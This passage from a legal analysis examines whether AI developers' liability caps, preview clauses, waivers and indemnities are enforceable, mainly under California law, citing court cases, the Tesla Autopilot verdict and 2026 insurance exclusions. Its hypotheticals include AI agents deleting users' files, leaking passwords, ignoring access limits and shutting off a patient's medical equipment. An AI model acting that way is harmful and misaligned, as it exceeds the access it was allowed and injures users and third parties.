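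The ruling decided only where the case would continue. But if a user never accepted a document, a liability cap in it should also be unenforceable.

Vetted users would struggle to make this argument, because they expressly accept the terms when they apply. xAI could have avoided its problem by making users tick a box to accept its terms.

Previews are less clear-cut because an engineer may pick a preview model from a menu without seeing the preview clause. Anthropic would reply that the engineer's company accepted the main contract, which incorporates the supplementary terms. That is a good answer if somebody at the company clicked to accept, but a weaker one if the company just started using the service, which Anthropic's contract also treats as acceptance.

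California law generally lets people cancel contracts they made before they turned 18, so a developer cannot count on enforcing a liability cap against a 16-year-old, even if the notice was prominent.

### Does the wording cover the harm?

A company that wants to be released from liability for its future carelessness must say so clearly in the agreement. In California, the agreement as a whole must make its effect clear to the person signing it, according to Daily Journal's *The hidden danger in fine print liability releases*.

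Broad wording can meet that test. In *Benedek v. PLC Santa Monica* (2002), a health club member hurt his knee when a television fell. He argued that he had accepted only the risks of exercising. The court enforced the release because it covered injuries on the premises whether or not the member was using exercise equipment.

Anthropic's ordinary liability limits are just as explicit, naming both negligence and strict product liability. OpenAI's clause for beta services names neither, so a customer could argue that it doesn't clearly cover OpenAI's own negligence. But a company with lawyers would have difficulty claiming that it misunderstood the words "no liability".

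When a contract's wording remains uncertain, California courts usually interpret it against the party that wrote it. To avoid this rule, Anthropic's contract provides that neither side counts as the drafter. The provision could matter in a dispute over which cap applies when a finished model uses a beta tool.

### Is the term unconscionable?

California courts look for unfairness both in how the parties made the contract and in what it contains. A take-it-or-leave-it form or a buried clause is evidence that the process was unfair, and a harshly one-sided term is evidence that the content is. A customer challenging a term must show some of both kinds of unfairness, but a lot of one can make up for little of the other.

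A start-up using an Anthropic preview has some evidence of both. It probably could not negotiate, and the $1,000 cap protects only Anthropic. Anthropic could answer that the start-up is a business, that the clause warned it about production use, and that it could have chosen a finished model instead. The last argument is weaker if only the preview could do the job.

Businesses usually lose when they challenge a waiver or liability cap in court. In *Food Safety Net Services v. Eco Safe Systems* (2012), a California appeals court upheld a clause in a contract to study food disinfection equipment that barred recovery of lost profits and other indirect losses. The court applied the clause to claims for both breach of contract and negligence.

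Businesses that challenge these terms do not always lose, however. In *A & M Produce v. FMC* (1982), a farming company bought a tomato-sorting machine under the manufacturer's printed form contract. The machine performed badly, and an appeals court refused to enforce the contract's warranty disclaimer and its exclusion of indirect losses. The company had little experience with such equipment and no real chance to bargain over the terms. A rural clinic trying its first AI agent would resemble that company more than JPMorganChase would.

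California treats physical injury differently from commercial loss. Under section 2719 of its Commercial Code, if a seller of consumer goods limits compensation for indirect losses from personal injury, the seller must prove that the limit is not unconscionable. If the loss is commercial, the buyer must prove that the limit is unconscionable. The section covers goods, and a court may well class a model accessed over the internet as a service. But judges can apply the same distinction to services, and they will generally be more sympathetic to an injured individual than to a business that lost sales.

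Even if a term goes too far, part of it may still bind the customer. Under OpenAI's contract, an unenforceable provision is to be changed only as much as necessary. An arbitrator who thought the beta clause too broad could stop it from covering OpenAI's worst conduct but still apply it to ordinary mistakes.

### Does public policy forbid the term?

Some terms are unenforceable even when both sides understood and negotiated them. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1872, invalidates contracts whose purpose is, directly or indirectly, to exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud, for wilful injury to others or their property, or for violations of law. It does not name ordinary negligence, so the courts have had to decide when people can waive claims for it.

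In the leading case, *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (Tobriner, 1963), a unanimous California Supreme Court held that a hospital's release was invalid because the agreement affected the public interest. Hugo Tunkl had signed it in 1956 as a condition of admission to a research hospital in Los Angeles, while in great pain and under sedation. He later sued over the alleged negligence of two doctors. The court listed six features of agreements that affect the public interest. An agreement needs only some of them to qualify, and the hospital's had all six.

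| Feature of the agreement | The research hospital | A vetted cyber model |
|---|---|---|
| The business is suitable for public regulation | Yes | Probably, since officials already review the strongest models |
| The service is very important, and some people need it | Yes | Arguable: some defenders may need it, but rival and older models exist |
| The provider serves anyone, or anyone who meets set standards | Yes, patients who suited its research | Largely, where applications are open; less so where the developer picks users itself |
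| The provider has much greater bargaining strength | Yes | Yes against a small firm, less so against a large bank |
| The contract is a standard form, with no option to pay more for protection | Yes | Usually for small customers |
| The customer or their property is under the provider's control | Yes | Partly: the customer decides which systems the model can reach |

Tobriner also addressed two points a developer would probably raise. The first is that the developer vets its users. The hospital admitted only patients who suited its research and teaching, and the court held that this selectiveness did not remove the public interest. A developer that accepts one applicant in ten could still be serving the public in this sense.

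Also, nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable care with a model so new. The hospital argued that research treatment likewise had no fixed standards, and that claims would divert money from medical research. The court answered that patients would still have to prove negligence, and that the standard of care would take into account that the treatment was experimental. By the same reasoning, a developer that took sensible precautions with an experimental model would not have been negligent, so it would not need a waiver to defend itself.

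Even so, most business customers would probably lose under this test. Tobriner accepted that parties to a private, voluntary deal may shift a risk from one to the other, and *Food Safety* applied his test to two businesses and upheld the clause. California courts have mostly used the test against companies that serve people with little choice. The California Supreme Court's *Santa Barbara v. Super. Ct* (2007) lists examples, including releases obtained by a residential landlord, a child care provider, a bank and a car repair shop. A hospital that had to defend itself against AI-assisted attacks, and could find only one suitable model, would have a better argument than a software company trying out a coding tool.

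#### Gross negligence

The *Santa Barbara* case arose from the death of Katie Janeway, a 14-year-old with cerebral palsy and epilepsy who attended a city summer camp. Her mother had told the city that Katie was prone to seizures, often in water, and had signed a release covering "any negligent act". The city assigned a counsellor to watch Katie swim. About an hour after a mild seizure, Katie dived into the pool, and the counsellor looked away for no more than 15 seconds. Katie disappeared from view. Lifeguards later pulled her from the bottom of the pool, and she died the next day.

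The court held that the release could not block a claim that the counsellor or the city had been grossly negligent, but it did not decide whether either had been. It defined gross negligence as a lack of "even scant care" or an extreme departure from ordinary standards of conduct.

Suppose a developer's own tests show that a preview agent deletes a user's files in one out of ten runs, and the developer launches it with no warning and no way to recover the files. An arbitrator could call that an extreme departure from ordinary care. If the developer also told customers that its tests had found no such problem, the customers could claim fraud. A developer that tested the agent thoroughly but missed a one-in-a-million failure would be negligent at most, and might not be negligent at all.

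In 2007, the court stated its rule for sports and recreation, but in 2025 it described that decision as a categorical bar on contracts that eliminate liability for gross negligence. Read literally, OpenAI's beta clause eliminates that liability. California courts would probably refuse to enforce that part of the clause, although the state's Supreme Court has not yet applied the rule to a software contract between companies. Anthropic's beta cap limits liability rather than excluding it entirely, but a court might treat so low a cap the same way.

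#### Wilful injury

The court's 2025 decision on damage caps arose from a dispute over a barbecue sauce. New England Country Foods had sold the sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's since 1999 and later hired VanLaw Food Products to make it. New England alleged that while it was negotiating a renewal with VanLaw, VanLaw secretly offered to copy the sauce and sell it to Trader Joe's directly. New England lost Trader Joe's as a customer and sought $6 million in lost profits and punitive damages. But the contract excluded lost profits and capped other damages at two years' revenue from the products, and a federal trial court dismissed the case.

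An appeals court asked California's Supreme Court whether section 1668 applies to a clause that limits damages without eliminating them. In *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc*, Liu (2025) wrote for a unanimous court that it does. A cap on damages for wilful injury is as invalid as a complete waiver, because otherwise people could agree in advance on a price for deliberately harming each other. The court also rejected VanLaw's argument that companies able to negotiate should be free to accept such limits.

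The ruling gives customers limited help because it does not cover a deliberate breach of contract. Liu explained that parties may still limit what they owe for breaking a promise, even if they break it for bad reasons. To escape a cap, a customer must show that the other side also violated a separate legal duty, such as the duty not to commit fraud.

If a developer promises a start-up six months of access to a preview and deliberately withdraws it after one month to serve a richer customer, that is a breach of contract, and the liability cap should hold. If the developer secretly uses the start-up's stored prompts to copy its product and take its largest customer, that could be an independent wrong of the kind New England alleged, in which case the cap would not limit damages for it.

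#### Violations of safety laws

In *Whitehead v. City of Oakland* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a release could not protect the city from a claim that it had negligently violated its statutory duty to keep a road safe. Ty Whitehead suffered a brain injury in 2017 when his front wheel hit a deep pothole on a training ride for a charity event in Oakland. That morning he had signed a release covering the route's owners, including the city. The court did not apply the six-feature test, because section 1668 itself forbids releases for violations of law.

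If a safety statute gives AI developers a similar duty, a customer's waiver should not excuse a negligent violation of it. But the court did not extend its holding to every statute. A concurring opinion noted that California law lets people waive rights that exist only for their own benefit, but not protections established for a public reason. A rule requiring tests for dangerous model abilities would probably protect the public, while a rule about invoice wording might protect only the customer.

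### Can someone waive a risk that nobody has measured?

Many waivers cover risks of unknown size. A diver who signs one, for example, cannot tell how likely a fatal accident is with a particular instructor. California courts have required waivers to make clear what the signer is giving up, but not to list every possible accident or its probability.

In a 1988 diving case, a waiver defeated a claim by the dead man's family. LexPlug's *Madison v. Superior Court* describes how Ken Sulejmanagic, 19, signed the waiver before taking a YMCA scuba course. He could not waive his relatives' own right to sue, but by accepting the risk of the instructor's negligence, he removed the duty of care on which their claim depended.

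Whitehead's release went further and covered even risks that were "not reasonably foreseeable at this time". The release failed because of the city's statutory duty, so the court did not need to decide whether such wording is valid.

An adult can therefore probably waive ordinary negligence claims involving an uncharacterised risk, at least for a voluntary activity. A manufacturer recruiting someone to test a household robot might write: "We have not measured how often this robot drops heavy objects or fails to notice a person. It may injure you in ways we have not thought of." A volunteer who reads this knows roughly what they are accepting, and would know much less from a general statement that the product comes "as is".

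It is harder to know whether the volunteer gets a fair exchange. The court in the hospital case was concerned partly because it could not be sure the patient had received enough in return for taking on the risk. The problem is worse when neither side can estimate the risk. Suppose a preview would save a wholesaler $20,000 but could cause a $500,000 loss, for which the developer would pay almost nothing. The wholesaler can't learn from the contract how likely that loss is. If the chance is 1%, the average loss is $5,000 and the deal is good, but if it is 10%, the average loss is $50,000 and the deal is bad.

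Courts will usually let a business take that gamble. They are more likely to intervene when the signer is an individual who needs the service, and they do not necessarily treat research like recreation. The 2007 camp decision cites *Vodopest v. MacGregor* (1996), in which Washington State's highest court invalidated a release related to medical research. *Vodopest* and *Tunkl* would support a person who tests an experimental AI system for managing their own illness, but not a hobbyist who volunteers to race a robot.

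Enforcement also depends on what the developer knows. If it has test results showing that the robot often drops things, a form describing that risk as unknown could be fraudulent. Section 1668 would then prevent the developer from relying on the waiver for that fraud. A developer that avoids obvious tests so that it can truthfully say it has no results should not expect to benefit either, because a complete failure to test might itself be gross negligence.

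#### Unknown claims that already exist

People sometimes cite another California provision, section 1542 of the Civil Code, when discussing unknown risks. It limits general releases, which people typically sign to settle a dispute, by preserving important claims that the signer did not know or suspect they had at the time. It usually doesn't apply to future accidents.

In April 1959 another driver hit William Casey's car from behind, and Casey reported that he was uninjured. About three weeks later he signed a release of all claims for "known and unknown" injuries in return for $490.90, exactly the estimated cost of repairing the car. In July a doctor found a fractured vertebra and a ruptured disc in his neck. In *Casey v. Proctor*, Peters (1963) held that the words "known and unknown" did not settle whether Casey had consciously given up claims for injuries he had not yet discovered, so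 a jury had to decide.

The evidence favored Casey. He had received nothing for injuries, nobody had discussed or negotiated over them, and the other driver was clearly at fault. Peters accepted that a person can knowingly take such a risk, even for a very small sum, but he required evidence of that intention beyond the wording of the form.

Suppose a preview model deletes a company's files in March, and in April the company accepts a payment and signs a general release. The company then discovers that the model had also sent its passwords to a stranger in March. Section 1542 might preserve this second claim because it already existed when the company signed. If the model instead first leaks the passwords in May, while the company is using it under a preview clause, no claim existed when the company accepted that clause, so section 1542 would not help. The company would have to rely on the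 rules about future harm.

### How warnings and terms have worked in AI cases

A warning can help a developer in court even if it is not an enforceable waiver. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim and never published it. On 19 May 2025, a state trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in *Walters v. OpenAI*. The court concluded that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT could be wrong and the journalist himself had doubts. It also found that Walters had not shown negligence or any loss that the law would compensate.

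Walters was not the user in the conversation, so OpenAI's win did not depend on him having waived his rights. The warnings mattered as evidence of how a reader would understand the answer and of the care OpenAI had taken. That reasoning suits defamation, where harm depends on someone believing a statement. It would help a developer much less if its agent deleted a database, because a deletion does the same damage whether or not anyone trusts the agent.

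*Raine v. OpenAI* is a harder case for the terms. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August over his conversations with ChatGPT. In its November 2025 response, OpenAI denied causing his death. It cited terms that required parental consent for users under 18, prohibited using the service for self-harm or trying to get around safeguards, and told users not to rely on ChatGPT's answers as their only source of truth. The response was a pleading, so a court had not yet tested these arguments.

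OpenAI can try to enforce those terms as a contract, but Adam's age is a problem because he was a minor. It could also cite them to argue that he used ChatGPT in ways it had forbidden. His parents could reply that a company should expect teenagers to ignore rules, especially if its product keeps the conversation going after they do. A ban is better evidence of reasonable care when the developer also enforces it.

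Lawyers were unsure in 2025 how well such terms would work. After OpenAI reworded its policy on legal and medical advice that October, Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) quoted Oliver Roberts of the law firm Holtzman Vogel, who called the change a shift in liability but added, "who knows if this is going to be sufficient". He also thought that if a user accused OpenAI of malpractice, the company could sue the user for breaking its terms. Another lawyer in the article, Anthony Davis, noted that a malpractice claim usually needs some agreement to give professional advice, so terms denying any such agreement could defeat the claim at the outset.

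### Why disclaimers rarely defeat product liability claims for injury

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, and others including Google, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims continue. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, the court treated Character.AI as a product rather than a service, which made strict product liability possible. Under that doctrine, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless.

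The court ruled before trial and did not find that the app was defective. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, which left that question unanswered. The ruling also came from a trial court applying Florida law, so it does not bind courts in California.

Whether an AI model is a product matters because companies have much less power to disclaim product liability than to limit their liability under a contract. The California Supreme Court explained why in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). A piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and struck William Greenman in the head. The manufacturer argued that he had waited too long to report a breach of warranty. The court held that the manufacturer's liability came from tort law, which covers civil wrongs, and not from a warranty, so the contract rules did not apply. It reasoned that a manufacturer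 should not be able to decide how much responsibility it has for its defective products.

A signed waiver does not necessarily bar a product liability claim for injury. In *Westlye v. Look Sports* (1993), a skier who had signed an agreement accepting rented equipment "as is" was injured when his bindings allegedly failed to release. A California appeals court held that the agreement did not bar his strict liability claim against the companies that supplied the equipment. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which judges often consult, adopts a similar general rule that sellers' disclaimers and buyers' waivers do not defeat otherwise valid claims for harm to people from new products.

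One good reason for the rule is that the manufacturer usually knows more about the product and can redesign it, while an ordinary buyer can only accept the terms or go without. Another is that manufacturers can insure against injuries and spread the cost over all their sales. Both reasons apply to a company selling a finished household robot to thousands of people, but less clearly to one lending a prototype to ten paid volunteers. That company might also argue that it has not yet put the robot on the market. Without strict liability, the volunteers would have to prove negligence, and a clear waiver could defeat their claim.

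Product liability does little for business customers who have lost only money, because California courts generally leave such losses to contract law. The wholesaler whose preview model ruined its ordering software therefore could not avoid the $1,000 cap by calling the model a defective product. If a court did accept a product claim over damage to a company's other property, Anthropic could point out that its ordinary limits expressly cover strict product liability. Courts are much more willing to enforce such a limit between companies than against an injured person.

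### Likely outcomes

The table gives likely results under California law for users who accepted clear terms. It does not cover people who never accepted them.

| User | Harm | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Lost revenue after a preview performs badly or disappears | The cap holds, even if the developer broke a promise deliberately |
| Business | Damaged data after ordinary negligence | The cap probably holds, especially if the customer could negotiate |
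| Small firm or freelancer with no power to negotiate | Financial loss under a standard preview clause | Uncertain; the cap is more likely to fail if it was hard to notice or there was no realistic alternative |
| Any business | Loss from the developer's gross negligence | A complete exclusion probably fails, and so may a very low cap |
| Any user | Fraud, or wilful injury that is more than a breach of contract | The waiver or cap fails |
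| Any user | Harm from a negligent violation of a public safety statute | The waiver probably fails, depending on the statute |
| Adult consumer | Financial loss from a wrong answer | The cap may hold, but proving that the developer is liable at all is often harder |
| Adult volunteer in a recreational test | Physical injury from ordinary negligence | A clear waiver probably holds |
| Adult who needs an experimental medical service | Physical injury from ordinary negligence | The waiver probably fails |
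| Adult consumer | Physical injury from a defective robot on general sale | The disclaimer fails |
| Adult consumer | Physical injury linked to a chatbot | Uncertain; the disclaimer probably fails if the court treats the chatbot as a product |
| Child | Physical injury | The terms are unlikely to work as a waiver, but the developer may use its warnings as evidence of care |

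## Who pays when the injured person never accepted the terms?

A contract between a developer and a user does not take away an outsider's right to sue. Suppose a security firm uses an early-access model to test a hospital's network, and the model switches off equipment that a patient depends on. Even if the firm accepted a liability cap, an as-is clause and an indemnity, the patient did not, and can sue the firm, the developer or both. Relatives of the person who signed can be in a weaker position. In the 1988 diving case, the family lost because the dead man had accepted the risk.

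The patient must still prove that someone was legally responsible, and then hope that this person or company can pay.

### Claims against the user and the developer

The simplest claim is usually negligence against the user. The security firm chose what to test, when, and which systems the model could reach, so a court can compare its choices with those of a careful tester. If the firm ran the model on live medical equipment with nobody watching, the patient has a strong case, though a small firm may have little money to pay damages.

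A negligence claim against the developer depends on evidence from inside the company, such as test results showing that the model often ignored limits on what it was allowed to access or change. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over such documents, but usually only after the claim survives an early motion to dismiss. If the risk was not yet understood and everyone behaved reasonably, the patient may have to bear the loss.

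A patient who brings a product liability claim does not have to prove carelessness but must identify a defect. Florida courts, for example, ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. However, US courts have not settled whether a hosted model is a product.

Negligence and product liability claims work best for injuries and damaged property. US courts are generally reluctant to let strangers use these claims to recover purely financial losses. A caterer that loses a week's orders while the hospital is offline would probably get nothing from the developer.

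### Causation and crimes by users

The outsider must also show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's carelessness or the product's defect. This becomes harder as similar models spread. After the June shutdown, Anthropic reported that eight other models could reproduce the exploit demonstration that came from the Fable bypass. Even if a victim proved that a criminal used Fable to write such an exploit, the defendant could still argue that the criminal could have got the same help elsewhere.

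US courts have traditionally treated a deliberate crime by someone else as breaking the chain of causation, unless the crime was a foreseeable result of what the defendant did. A developer with a vetted access programme would struggle to argue that misuse was unforeseeable, since it set up the programme to prevent misuse. OpenAI warns applicants that its checks will not stop all misuse. But foreseeing misuse does not by itself make a developer negligent, and the checks are evidence that it took care.

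The victim's case is strongest when the developer ignored a specific warning. If automated filters flagged an account 40 times in a month and the developer left it open, a jury could blame the developer for the next attack. The case is weaker if a thief stole an access key from a well-run firm and used it once, because the developer may have had no chance to act.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A case about driver-assistance software shows how a jury can divide blame between a careless user and the company that supplied the technology. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but it needs an attentive driver. It would have limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit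 a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Earlier Autopilot lawsuits had not involved a victim outside the car, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame. He had accepted the system's limits through the car's touchscreen before first using Autopilot's steering feature, which Tesla labelled "beta", and he admitted he was responsible for driving safely.

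Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) that a jury should decide whether Autopilot was defective and whether Tesla had given adequate warnings. McGee's admission did not settle the matter, because an injury can have several legal causes.

The evidence against Tesla included these points:

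- The car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither sounded an alert nor braked.
- The owner's manual said that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers use it elsewhere. An expert testified that Tesla had the technology to prevent this.
- McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months. He often pulled over, put the car in park and then drive, and carried on with Autopilot. Tesla had recorded this behaviour but had not significantly restricted his use.

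The on-screen messages did not give Tesla an automatic defence. Bloom thought they were closer to instructions than warnings, because they told drivers what to do without mentioning the risk of injury or death.

Benavides's estate and Angulo could sue over inadequate warnings even though neither victim had used the car. But Bloom dismissed their claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented what Autopilot could do, because they had not themselves relied on Tesla's statements. A hospital patient could face the same obstacle if a developer had misled only the security firm about a model's safety.

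An expert for the plaintiffs wanted to testify that putting beta software in mass-produced cars was itself dangerous. Bloom excluded this opinion because the expert had not explained what Tesla meant by "beta" or why a beta version would be less safe. A person injured by a preview model would likewise need evidence of an actual fault beyond the "preview" label.

#### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. These awards total $42.6 million, Tesla's share of about $129 million in losses. The plaintiffs could not collect the other $86 million or so from Tesla.

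The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which made up 82% of what Tesla owed. Punitive damages punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, and Florida law allows them only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. It argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation owed. Tesla also cited *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court had earlier that year rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. Bloom had already found *Banner* different because the plaintiffs in her court had evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers and could have reduced them. She refused Tesla's request in a decision made public on 20 February 2026.

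Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that on 9 July Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation objects to punishing the company when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling is known.

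| Possible outcome | What Tesla would owe |
|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages cut to three times the compensation | $170.4 million |
| Punitive damages cut to the same amount as the compensation, as Tesla argues the US Constitution requires | $85.2 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million |
| Tesla wins on liability | $0 |

### How a hosted model differs from a car

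A car is plainly a product, and the Tesla itself caused the crash. A hosted model usually acts through other companies' software, so its developer can blame the security firm's settings, the hospital's old equipment or a faulty tool that someone else built. McGee, the driver, was careless, whereas the worst harm from a cyber model may come from a criminal's deliberate misuse.

The consumer expectations test is also harder to apply. Ordinary people drive cars, and Tesla's public statements influenced what they expected of Autopilot, but the approved users of a restricted cyber model are professionals who know that it makes mistakes. Lawyers for an injured patient would probably rely on the alternative design test instead, for instance by showing that the developer could have made the model require confirmation before shutting down a device.

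An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers may be more exposed to blame than Tesla in one respect, because it can close an account within seconds, while Tesla could not take McGee's foot off the accelerator. The developer's logs may also show a pattern like McGee's 23 strikeouts. If it stores prompts to detect misuse and does not act on what it finds, those records will help the victim.

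The case is therefore useful mainly as an example of shared fault. A trial court ruled under Florida law, and it did not decide whether AI models are products or when a developer is liable for a user's crime.

### How much of a judgment an indemnity can recover

An indemnity moves the loss to the user only after the developer has paid the judgment or at least owes it, and only up to the amount the user can pay.

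Suppose several injured patients win $50 million from a developer, and the security firm had agreed to cover such claims without a limit. The firm has only $3 million, so it pays the developer that amount and closes, and the developer bears the other $47 million. The developer would have recovered the same amount if the firm had promised to pay only up to $3 million.

The patients still receive $50 million if the developer has it. A start-up developer with $20 million could pay at most $23 million, including the $3 million from the firm. The indemnity might also come too late, since the developer could go bankrupt while trying to collect it.

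The patients can collect much less if each defendant owes only its own share of the damages, as Tesla did under Florida's rule. Suppose a similar rule applies, the patients' losses are $50 million, and a jury assigns 33% of the fault to the developer and 67% to the firm. The developer owes $16.5 million and the firm owes $33.5 million. If only $3 million is available from the firm, the patients collect $19.5 million in total.

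An indemnity would reduce the patients' recovery further. If it covers the $16.5 million the developer pays them, the developer competes with the patients for the firm's remaining money. A bankruptcy court that divided the $3 million in proportion to the claims would give the patients $2.01 million and the developer $990,000. The patients would end up with $18.51 million, nearly $1 million less than without the indemnity, even though the contract leaves their legal rights intact.

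California generally makes careless defendants jointly responsible for economic losses such as medical bills, so an injured person can collect the full amount from whichever defendant has money. For pain and suffering, each defendant pays only according to its share of the fault.

### The insurance exclusions of 2026

A small firm can normally make a large indemnity more credible by buying insurance. But in 2026, insurers began excluding generative AI from the standard policies that many American businesses carry.

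The Insurance Services Office, part of the analytics company Verisk, writes model policy wording that insurers across the United States use. *Insurance Gaps Mean Tech Acquisitions Can Inherit AI Liabilities* (Walter, 2026) describes three new exclusions that the office dated January 2026. "Personal and advertising injury" in the table covers wrongs such as defamation.

| Form | What the exclusion removes |
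|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI, in policies for products and completed work |

Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes a broad definition of generative AI, which includes any machine-based learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code. The words "arising out of" in the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) do not distinguish between a company that builds a model and one that only uses it.

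Insurers do not have to add these exclusions, and it is unclear how many have. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* reports that the broadest one is beginning to appear on policies. A firm may not notice the exclusion, because a certificate of insurance typically shows a policy's limits but not its exclusions.

Standard general liability policies usually cover some promises to pay for injuries or property damage that another company is liable for. A security firm that agreed to indemnify a developer may have counted on this cover. If its insurer adds the broadest exclusion at renewal, the firm loses the cover for AI-related claims but must still indemnify the developer.

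Suppose the firm in the $50 million example also has a $10 million policy.

| Terms and insurance | Paid by the firm and its insurer | Left with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | $0 | $50 million |
| Indemnity, no insurance | $3 million | $47 million |
| Indemnity, with a policy that covers the claim | $13 million | $37 million |
| Indemnity, with a policy that excludes generative AI | $3 million | $47 million |

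The exclusion therefore costs the developer $10 million. The judgment is so large that the firm loses its $3 million with or without insurance. If the judgment were $5 million, the firm would survive with coverage but go bankrupt under the exclusion.

The new exclusions matter less for many ordinary cyberattacks. Standard general liability policies do not usually count electronic data as property, so they would not have paid for wiped records anyway. Firms insure against that loss through cyber or professional liability policies, which the three forms do not change. But some insurers have added broader exclusions of their own. Walter describes an "absolute" exclusion from W.R. Berkley that applies to professional liability (errors and omissions) policies and to directors and officers policies.

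Another new form excludes punitive damages. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reported that the Insurance Services Office proposed it, also to take effect in January. Under a policy with that exclusion, the insurer would not cover the $200 million in punitive damages in an award like the one against Tesla, even if it covered the rest.

A security firm can protect itself by reading the full list of policy changes before accepting an indemnity and at every renewal. It should also keep its old policies. Walter notes that an old policy without an AI exclusion may still cover an incident that happened while it was in force, and that if the insurer later added an exclusion, this can support the argument that the earlier wording was broader.

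### Should developers be strictly liable?

Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares it with the rule in many places that tiger owners must pay for injuries their animals cause, however carefully they kept them. The proposal goes further than strict product liability, under which the victim must still prove a defect.

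The case for strict liability is strongest where the risks are not yet well understood. Courts cannot easily decide what reasonable care requires when nobody knows how a model will fail, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Under strict liability, the victim would not need to prove carelessness. The developer would also have a reason to look for dangers that no existing standard requires it to test for.

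The liability rule would also affect whether a developer launches a model. Suppose a developer expects a $20 million profit from a model that will cause outsiders $30 million in harm despite all reasonable precautions. Under negligence law, it would owe them nothing, so it would launch. Under strict liability, it would lose $10 million, so it would wait, restrict access or improve the model.

The same example also supports an objection to the proposal. If the model also helps defenders prevent $50 million in damage to people who pay the developer nothing, launching it produces a net benefit of $40 million. Strict liability would still discourage the launch, because the developer would pay for the harm but not be paid for most of the benefit. This objection is serious for early access programmes, which aim to protect people who never become customers.

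In the Tesla appeal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) warns that large verdicts act as an "innovation tax" and that companies will abandon new safety features if a reckless user can make them liable. A developer could make the same argument about giving defenders a powerful model. But the brief doesn't measure how many features companies have dropped, and its backers include an insurance trade association with an interest in smaller awards. The jury also blamed the driver for two-thirds of the harm, which reduced the compensation Tesla owed. A strict liability rule for AI could likewise divide responsibility between the developer and a reckless user.

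Kahn raises three other objections. The first is that strict liability might not work. Victims would still have to prove causation, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer. If a developer has $1 billion, the threat of a $100 billion judgment deters it no more than a $1 billion one. Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance, but insurers' recent exclusions suggest coverage might be expensive or unavailable.

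Strict liability could also limit open-source development. A company cannot recall a model it has published, but it would be responsible for every later use, including use by people who had removed the safeguards. Supporters might reply that these are good reasons to hesitate before publishing a dangerous model. The burden would be harder to justify for a small research group whose model adds little to what is already available.

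The third objection is that AI companies might move into their customers' businesses. A developer that must pay for a security firm's mistakes may prefer to do the testing itself so it can supervise the work. Anthropic already gives some customers a list of flaws without giving them direct access to Mythos. Strict liability could lead more developers to do the same, which might make accidents rarer but would leave independent testers with less work.

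A narrower rule could apply only to physical injury and damage to critical systems, and only to the most capable hosted models. It would protect the hospital patient without making developers pay for every bad answer. Developers would still have a reason to reject small firms that could not help pay for an accident, so the rule might work better with a shared insurance fund that also covers vetted users.

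## Which statutes and regulators limit these terms?

From 9 December 2026, people injured in the European Union by newly launched software will be able to claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless, and no contract can take that right away. English law also bans some waivers, but the injured person must prove more. A US Senate bill would make waivers in AI contracts unenforceable, but Congress has not passed it.

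### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

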